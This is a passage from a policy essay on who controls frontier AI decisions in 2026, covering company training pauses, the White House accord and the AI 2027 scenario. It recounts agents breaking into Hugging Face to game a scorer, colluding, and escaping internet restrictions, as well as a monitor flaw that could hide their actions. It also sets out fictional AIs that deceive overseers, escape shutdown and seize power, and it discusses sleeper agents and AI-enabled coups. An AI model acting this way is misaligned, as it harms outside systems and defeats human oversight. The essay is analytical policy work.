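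Whether a company can set military policy by refusing to sell depends on how many other suppliers there are. While Google, OpenAI and xAI are willing to sell, one company's refusal is an ordinary commercial decision, and Anthropic is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense. If every capable company refused, or if only one existed, its executives would be setting military policy. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* is close to that position.

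### Could a president compel a laboratory?

The courts let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic but blocked much of its effort to punish the company. Nobody tested whether the government could force Anthropic to work for it, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

It is unclear whether that would have worked. The act clearly lets a president put defence orders ahead of others, but it is less clear that he can use it to rewrite a company's terms or demand a product the company doesn't offer. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, though the department can sometimes order the supplier to accept. Unlike Truman in the steel case, a president using the act could at least point to a statute. Judges who were reluctant to interfere with wartime purchasing in April might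 defer to the president again. Even Lin rejected Anthropic's broadest argument, that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products.

Winning in court might also give the president less than he wanted. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude and could have ignored the bans without Anthropic knowing, but it needed the company's help to get the next model. Researchers forced to build that model could resign, or do the work badly in ways officials would struggle to detect. Compulsion is therefore most useful for a model the government already has, and that model loses value faster as AI progress speeds up.

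The companies and the President get along much better in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain cooperates with him to stay in his favour, and even the five rivals he shuts down in the slowdown ending agree not to sue. Anthropic, by contrast, sued ten days after Trump's announcement. If one of the five had sued as quickly, the President might have faced an injunction within a month, and a month matters a great deal in the scenario.

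But OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon is closer to what *AI 2027* predicts. A president who wants to merge the state with a leading laboratory needs only one willing partner. The court cases happened because Anthropic objected and had billions of dollars at stake. If a company and the White House both wanted a deal, neither would have a reason to go to court, and an outsider might lack standing to sue.

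## The pauses of 2026: executives decide

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models and shelved another it had planned to release. Anthropic suspended part of its own training for several weeks. No court, legislature or regulator ordered either company to stop, so these decisions are the strongest real-world evidence for the insider premise.

### OpenAI stops twice

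The first halt came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release.

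On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was therefore pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

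OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires stronger safeguards for a model with critical capabilities, both during development and before release. That explains the restrictions on Astra, but it explains the two-week halt less well, since OpenAI says it used that time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI also writes the framework, plans to revise it, and decides whether a model has reached its thresholds.

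Both statements use "we" without naming the person or body that made these decisions. Neither mentions the Safety and Security Committee, whose powers the attorneys general of California and Delaware had protected a year earlier. The committee may have approved everything in private, but the public has no way to tell.

The August statement does give some employees the job of stopping work. OpenAI's new monitoring system sends its most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the safety researchers have to ask a committee to stop Agent-4. OpenAI's staff can now stop a suspicious run before executives decide, though executives could presumably restart it.

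The second halt began after 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the live internet despite OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. It also gave up training the model involved.

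OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October. It had restarted training three days after Florida filed its motion for a freeze, which OpenAI had answered by pointing to the pause. Eight more states sued on 14 October, almost two weeks after training resumed but before OpenAI announced it.

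During the September pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the Safety and Security Committee halted the release against the executives' wishes, that would be good evidence against critics who call the nonprofit's control illusory, but the committee's power remains untested if the executives withdrew the model themselves.

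### Anthropic pauses without a pledge

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic paused some work that summer anyway. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and on 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported another from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models.

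By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, with new monitoring. Some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software. Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

Anthropic's statement cites no policy that required it to stop, and the old pledge might not have covered such a partial halt either. But a voluntary pledge does little to determine whether a company pauses, since the same people could drop this one in February and pause without it in August.

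People well below the chief executive made some of the important decisions. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. Executives may control the decision to pause, but they depend on others to find a reason for it. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it began looking for incidents in July only because OpenAI had disclosed one.

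### What outsiders could do

Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Commission's powers could have stopped training in America, and Florida's motion was still undecided in mid-November.

OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, review its internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The nonprofits had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

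Outsiders had no obvious way to end a pause either. President Trump opposed slowing down, but no ordinary law requires a company to train a model. He could have threatened OpenAI as his administration had threatened Anthropic, but he would have had the same difficulty compelling good research.

The executives therefore had a real choice, training would probably have continued without their decisions, and nobody else could have overruled them quickly. But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted only 25 days in total, which probably delayed its progress by no more than a month or two, and Astra still came out in September. Shelving the model could matter more, depending on how long OpenAI holds it back and whether a rival releases something similar.

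### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

A company that pauses alone risks falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a way for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

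His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

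Anthropic committed only to the first step, which gives outsiders much better information but no power to stop a training run. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI division, posted that "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an internal model like Agent-4.

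On 15 September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He and Amodei differ over whether companies need to coordinate, and Zuckerberg's approach would leave even more of the decision to executives.

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. This opposition matters because the third step is up to governments, and the second needs Washington to protect companies from antitrust suits like the AI subscribers'. Trump therefore has close to a veto over a coordinated slowdown, but not over a pause by one company.

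In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei and his peers set the pace at all. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that binds everyone would tend to preserve its lead.

Amodei partly met this objection in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by asking for legislation. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves that judgement with Anthropic.

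### An accord without enforcement

On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common government-appointed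 auditor and no single testing method. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

The auditors could still embarrass a company into pausing. A board committee could order a pause, though board members are insiders too. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, apparently the same size as the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. He didn't say who would sit on his committee or whether it could stop anything.

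Four days before the accord, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could help them avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but it falls far short of the joint limits on AI in Plan A.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power over individual companies. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can demand documents and sue over deceptive or anticompetitive conduct, but it doesn't license AI models. An investigation might make executives more cautious long before the FTC issued an order.

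### Chosen or forced?

Altman has said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause. He can't have meant legally, but he may have meant that no sensible chief executive would have carried on. If so, replacing Altman would not have changed the decision, and whoever created the pressure had the leverage.

Requests for a court-ordered freeze can't have caused the pauses, though fear of ordinary liability could have. Florida asked for its freeze only after OpenAI's September pause had begun, and the eight states and four nonprofits sued later still. The AI employees' open letter did come before Anthropic's pause, but it contained no threat to leave.

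Public disclosure is a more plausible cause. The victim of OpenAI's first known break-in was another company, which had no reason to keep quiet, and a British government body reported one of Anthropic's incidents.

The effect of a coming share sale is harder to predict. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to US regulators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A pause could delay products and disappoint investors, but another break-in just before the sale might be worse. The wish to protect a lead could explain Amodei's call for everyone to slow down, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's August pause well, because that pause slowed only Anthropic.

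We learn little about an executive from a pause ordered after a public scandal, and more from a decision made in private. To use invented numbers, suppose a chief executive who cares about safety would pause 95 per cent of the time after a well-publicised break-in, and one who cares only about the company's reputation would pause 80 per cent of the time. The executive who cares about safety is then only about 1.2 times as likely to pause. If nobody outside the company knows about the problem, the figures might be 60 and 10 per cent, making that executive six times as likely to pause.

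Anthropic made some of the 2026 pauses. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. All this came before the July disclosures, so it wasn't a response to them.

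These examples are still not conclusive. A model that cheats is also a worse product, so a purely commercial company might have done the same. Anthropic described these decisions in its August statement, when it had an interest in looking careful, and a company is less likely to publicise the times it found a problem and kept going. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see.

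Better evidence would come from inside the companies.

| Evidence | Points to free choice | Points to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Dated messages and minutes | Executives discuss a pause as soon as staff find the problem | They discuss it only after lawyers, customers or journalists ask |
| Problems that stayed secret | The company stopped work for these too | It carried on |
| Options the executives considered | Continuing was a serious option, and somebody argued for it | Lawyers or investors had already ruled it out |
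| Decision to resume | Tests met conditions set in advance | Attention had faded, or a rival had released a model |
| Companies under similar pressure | They act differently under different leaders | They all act alike |

The public evidence on the last two points is mixed. OpenAI set conditions before it resumed training in October, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them. Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown while Amodei argued for one, yet Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all delayed something in 2026.

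The lawsuits may eventually reveal the rest, as Musk's did for Altman's 2023 dismissal. Even if Florida, the eight other states and the FTC never stop a training run, they could all obtain similar records about the pauses.

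## The AI system as a decision-maker: fiction and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's executives decided to pause training because AI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nobody at the company had chosen the attack, nor had any committee or president, and OpenAI connected the agents to it only a week after it ended. If the agents' behaviour counts as a decision, it was one of the most consequential of the year.

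### What Agent-4 decides

The committee's vote is the only branch point in *AI 2027*, but Agent-4 makes at least three choices that matter about as much. It stays at OpenBrain instead of trying to escape, because it expects to gain more by earning trust there. It hides a line of research that could expose its misalignment. It also plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4's goals instead of the Spec, OpenBrain's document on how its models should behave.

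Each of these choices affects what the committee's vote can achieve. If Agent-4 had escaped in September, the committee would have been voting in October on a system it no longer controlled. If Agent-4 had shared the research, OpenBrain might have discovered the misalignment without a leak or a vote. If Agent-4 had built Agent-5 to follow the Spec, even the vote to race might have ended well.

The story has two versions of the committee's vote but only one version of Agent-4, based on the writers' best guess about how a misaligned AI in its position would behave. This is reasonable in a forecast, but it makes the human vote look like the main uncertainty. Predicting how an AI more capable than its overseers would behave is at least as hard as predicting how ten people would vote.

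Some readers will object that software can't choose anything. *AI 2027* has a footnote for people who doubt that AI can understand anything, suggesting they read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". Reading "chooses" as "behaves as if it chooses" similarly works for predicting what will happen next, though it works less well for deciding who should take the blame.

### The same shutdown with a different Agent-4

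The AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, and Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down.

In this version Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. It prefers this to escaping alone because the theft gives it computing power, a possible ally and an innocent explanation. At DeepCent, the stolen copy makes a pact with the Chinese company's own model, which is also misaligned. A whistleblower then leaks the safety team's memo, as before. The President has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival American company's model, test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but he orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4.

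China also freezes its copies, but by then Agent-4 has already spread to computers elsewhere. In November Agent-4 publishes itself online and offers to help dozens of governments, and more than a dozen begin using it. By December it and the Chinese model have access to weapons in several countries. They put their chance of taking over by force at only 10 per cent, so they negotiate with Elara-3 instead. The White House accepts the deal because it sees no better option.

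| | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Competing AIs |
|---|---|---|
| What humans do | Restrict Agent-4, then shut it down | Order OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down |
| What Agent-4 does | Stays at OpenBrain and lies until researchers catch it | Gets a copy out before the order, then spreads worldwide |
| How it ends | Humans stay in control | The two misaligned AIs get three-quarters of space, and a US-led world government gets the rest |

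Humans make the cautious choice in both stories, but Agent-4's response largely determines how much that choice achieves. Agent-4's decision to publish itself is also closer to decisive than the committee's vote, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

The comparison is imperfect because the later scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI persuasion more important. The rival companies probably make the ending milder, since without Elara-3 the President would have had no trustworthy AI to rely on after the shutdown. If Agent-4 had resisted in a world with only OpenBrain, humans might have ended up with nothing. Both stories are fiction, so neither shows how a real AI would behave.

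### What the agents did in July 2026

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of a model with its own task. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They reached private data and code by using login credentials that people had exposed online and flaws in the company's systems.

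These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. There was far too much text for the three of them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They warn that it made mistakes and that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

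The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. They had found a way to produce the flags without using the intended flaws, but expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them. They hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason.

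OpenAI gives a simpler motive: the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had reported the same in July, quoting a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's account overlaps with the other one, since 89 of the 100 agents also mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents feared, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

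About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but few seem to have refused. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, so at most about 50 of them stayed out. The rest of the 500 had presumably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using its stolen access. A third, apparently the same agent that had found the way into Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for private data because it considered this social engineering. No agent told a human what was happening. Between three and six considered it, but some thought reporting wasn't their job and others saw no way to do it.

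People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier.

| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
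| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test four days later.

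### Did training make the decision?

The argument that the agents made a pivotal choice has three premises: they could have acted differently, their actions changed the outcome, and no human made the decision at the time. One objection is that training fixed their behaviour, so the decision was really OpenAI's.

There is good evidence that training contributed. OpenAI found that the main model cheated and probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch more often as its training went on. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

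This evidence comes from the company whose training is in question. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour.

But training produced a tendency, and circumstances affected whether an agent acted on it. The agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were hard and when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software from its public products. OpenAI controlled most of these circumstances as well as the training.

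Only one agent refused, and its refusal does not prove that the others could have done the same. Copies of a model can behave differently without any of them making a choice. Language models usually select each word partly at random, so two copies in the same position can diverge by chance. These agents also had different tasks, amounts of time left and messages to read.

A better sign of choice is that an agent's behaviour depends on the reasons it considers, as some of these agents' behaviour did. The one that wanted to email a researcher dropped the idea after the veto. Another planned an experiment to learn about the scorer but abandoned it after estimating that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit.

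An agent's written reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour, though. Researchers could test this by restarting many copies from the same moment and changing one reason, such as by promising full marks to any agent that correctly reports an impossible task. If far fewer then joined the attack, that would show their behaviour depended on reasons and not just on chance. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

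Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think that a person's decision can be fully caused by her upbringing and circumstances and still be hers, provided that she responds to reasons. By that standard, some of the agents probably made choices. But the objection from training is stronger for AI than for people, because OpenAI selected the data and rewards that shaped nearly all of its model's dispositions, and no parent or employer has that much control over a person.

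### One model, hundreds of copies

The agents' behaviour as a group clearly changed the outcome, since there would otherwise have been no attack, but it is much less clear that any one agent was pivotal. When one found a way in, others soon reproduced it, so one agent's refusal would probably have made little difference unless that agent was among the few that made the first discoveries.

Even a very high rate of refusal might not have prevented the attack. If each of the 533 established agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to attack, the chance that at least one would be willing would still be 1 − 0.99⁵³³, or about 99.5 per cent. A group of five or six attackers would have achieved less than a group of 700, but it might still have got in.

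A single agent could have ended the attack by reporting it to the right person. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 0.25 per cent chance of alerting a human, there was a 95 per cent chance that at least one would. None did, so each agent's true chance was probably lower. That may be partly because the agents had no obvious person to tell.

Copies of one model, however, share nearly all their dispositions, so they behave more like the bloc of executives who vote together on a committee than like hundreds of independent people. The pivotal fact about July was how willing the model was to join in. OpenAI's training had largely produced that willingness, though nobody there intended it.

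The third premise, that no human made the decision at the time, is true in a narrow sense. OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and in its summary it calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But employees decided to let the June run continue and to restart the tests on 7 July. If they had stopped testing, the attack would not have happened, so they were pivotal too, though they did not know they were deciding whether anyone would attack Hugging Face.

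Several actors can be pivotal at once, so the agents' decisions can be pivotal even if the developers' were too. It makes sense to hold OpenAI responsible for the attack, since it trained the agents, chose the test and can pay for the damage. But predicting the next attack also requires studying how the AI behaves.

Attributing the attack to OpenAI only weakly supports the insider premise. The people who mattered most were probably engineers who rewarded the wrong behaviour without noticing and staff who underestimated an alert. OpenAI also didn't stop the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents lacked decisive leverage because an outside company could still end their access.

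### When an AI refuses

An AI could also change an outcome by refusing to act. Leaders who want to seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group replaces those people with AI. If the AI also refused unlawful orders, the group would face a similar obstacle.

Developers already ask for some of this. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude may refuse to take part, but it should not deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. For now, the constitution also basically rules out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, require models to obey the law but tell them not to enforce it, for example by whistleblowing.

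A written policy does not guarantee what a model will do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain assures the government that an early model will refuse malicious requests, while the company's safety team wonders whether the model's good behaviour is deep or shallow. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but still took part. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely made a material difference to what the agents did.

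Even if a model refused orders reliably, its refusals would restrain a company's customers more than its owners. OpenAI gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions because they had got in the way of analysing the attack. That was a sensible use, but it shows that a developer can have a version that the public never sees. An owner could retrain or replace a model that refused an order. For refusal to be a lasting check on owners, someone outside the company would have to verify which version was running.

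Refusal by AI is also closer to all-or-nothing than refusal by humans. If an unlawful order requires 100 soldiers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.003 per cent. If it instead requires 100 copies of one model that behave identically, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the model's training makes it refuse, the chance that they all obey is 90 per cent.

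The main objection of principle is that an AI able to refuse a government's orders holds a veto nobody gave it. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic, and the courts took about six months to rule on its response. An AI might have to judge an order in seconds, with less information. If it wrongly refused one in 1,000 lawful instructions, a government that gave it 100,000 a day would face 100 mistaken refusals daily.

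If OpenAI made the agents' decision in July, then by the same reasoning the veto belongs to whoever trains the AI to refuse. On that view, the danger is that a private company's staff decide which government orders an AI will carry out. A legislature could reduce that danger by writing a short list of orders that every military AI must refuse, such as orders to fire on peaceful protesters. The legislature would then have given the AI its veto, much as the law requires soldiers, who are also unelected, to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

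Making the veto strong enough would still be hard. A determined owner who can always shut down or retrain the AI can remove the veto. But if the AI can prevent shutdown or retraining, humans may be unable to correct it when it is wrong or misaligned, as with Agent-4 in the scenario of competing AIs.

Reporting avoids part of this problem. An AI with a secure way to alert a court or an inspector wouldn't need the power to block anything, because humans would decide what to do next. There would be false alarms, and an owner might cut the connection, but the inspector could treat a sudden loss of contact as a warning. The agents that considered reporting the attack on Hugging Face had no such channel, and it would be fairly easy to find out whether they would have used one.

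## The good ending of AI 2027: a committee with control of superintelligence

After the vote to slow down in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that follows orders from the members of the Oversight Committee. Nearly everyone survives and grows richer, but the *AI 2027* summary labels this outcome "OpenBrain Committee takeover".

### From six projects to one

The outside researchers who join OpenBrain in October help it replace Agent-4 with Safer-1, a weaker model that has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but any scheming would show up in reasoning the researchers can read. They study where that reasoning departs from the Spec, and by January 2028 they have trained an aligned model, Safer-2. Safer-2 helps them check the more capable Safer-3. In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, the superintelligence.

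OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of this detour. In November the President closes the five rival American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, but OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs are still about equally capable in December. OpenBrain doesn't begin to pull ahead until February, and then only slowly. The American rivals' leaders cooperate partly because they get a place in the merged project. The new committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

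The merger keeps the number of people with a vote at ten or raises it to as many as 20, but it reduces the number of leading American projects from six to one. Before the merger, a rival chief executive could refuse to work with OpenBrain and still have a powerful AI, whereas afterwards he has one vote on a committee that controls all the projects' AIs.

An aligned AI follows orders, but the Spec is vague about whose orders. It seems to put the company's leaders at the top. Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world, though they describe it to themselves in nobler terms. An executive might think he has to act before the President makes the AIs loyal to himself. The President might think it crazy for an unelected executive to hold so much power.

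### Why nobody seizes power

Some members have scruples. Others fear that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AI would betray them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment team while it is trying to save their lives. A secret loyalty would also be hard to hide in Safer-1, because its reasoning is readable. The ambitious members decide to wait.

Meanwhile, the committee adopts rules. The full committee must sign off on any change to the Spec, and its formal orders override those of individual leaders. The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later AIs. Every member, with help from staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's dealings with the models.

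These rules protect the members from one another, but they do little to protect anybody else from the committee.

The 2028 presidential election tests the committee's restraint. The Vice President is running, and few members support his opponent, but the committee still votes to give both campaigns the same AI help. The logs prevent anyone from getting more in secret. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, which satisfies most voters. He wins easily in November after trailing badly in March.

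The election is less fair than it looks. In May the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. *AI 2027* credits the Vice President's recovery to a treaty with China, a slower arms build-up and more openness. But he belongs to the administration that backed OpenBrain, so an assistant that makes voters feel better about AI probably helps him even if it never mentions the election.

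By 2029 the government has a superintelligent surveillance system, and the AI is skilled enough at public relations to smooth over much of the dissent. The assistant on people's phones tries to answer honestly, "except on certain topics".

Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede in an appendix to *AI 2027* that this arrangement can't last. Once people understand how much power the committee has, they will want it back, and the members will have to either give it up or use the AI to end democracy. The co-authors find both outcomes plausible and think the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028.

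The hopeful outcome depends on the committee members disagreeing. Congress could do little if every AI in the government, the economy and the army opposed it. But if the committee is split, the AIs won't serve just one side, and a dissenting member can go to Congress or the press. Congress might then gain control of the AI and eventually return that control to the public. In the other outcome, members hold on to power because they are ambitious, or because they fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their past crimes. The AI can offer them a plan with very little risk of failure.

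The good ending therefore requires luck with the committee as well as with alignment. The same appendices list "virtuous people winning power struggles" among the things that had to go right.

### An argument in four steps

The danger can be set out as an argument:

1. Measures that prevent an AI takeover leave fewer projects and people in control of the most capable AI.
2. People who control a superintelligence no longer need human supporters.
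3. They can therefore ignore courts, legislatures and voters.
4. Some of them will.

Step 1 is true of only some safety measures. Merging companies and keeping secrets from foreign spies concentrate control. Published research, outside audits and whistleblower protections spread it, as Plan A tries to do. Racing can also concentrate control, which is part of the case for Plan A.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

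Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the second step. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, though coup plotters have never needed everyone's cooperation. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

Davidson explains why in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid killing one another. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to convince each soldier that the others have already joined. But the plotters still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

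AI could remove this dependence in three ways. Most openly, leaders could replace their staff with AI that puts their orders first. A president could argue that military robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the army might deploy the robots before anyone had decided what they should do when his orders conflict with the law.

An AI's loyalty could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his researchers with obedient AIs. He could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would make its successors loyal to him too. Eventually the army might buy robots that had passed every test but would still side with him in a coup. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it.

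Finally, a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. They might use the best AI for hacking to take over an army's machines, or the best AI for designing weapons to build their own force without hiring anyone who could report them. An AI that excelled at political strategy could help them win elections and find legal loopholes.

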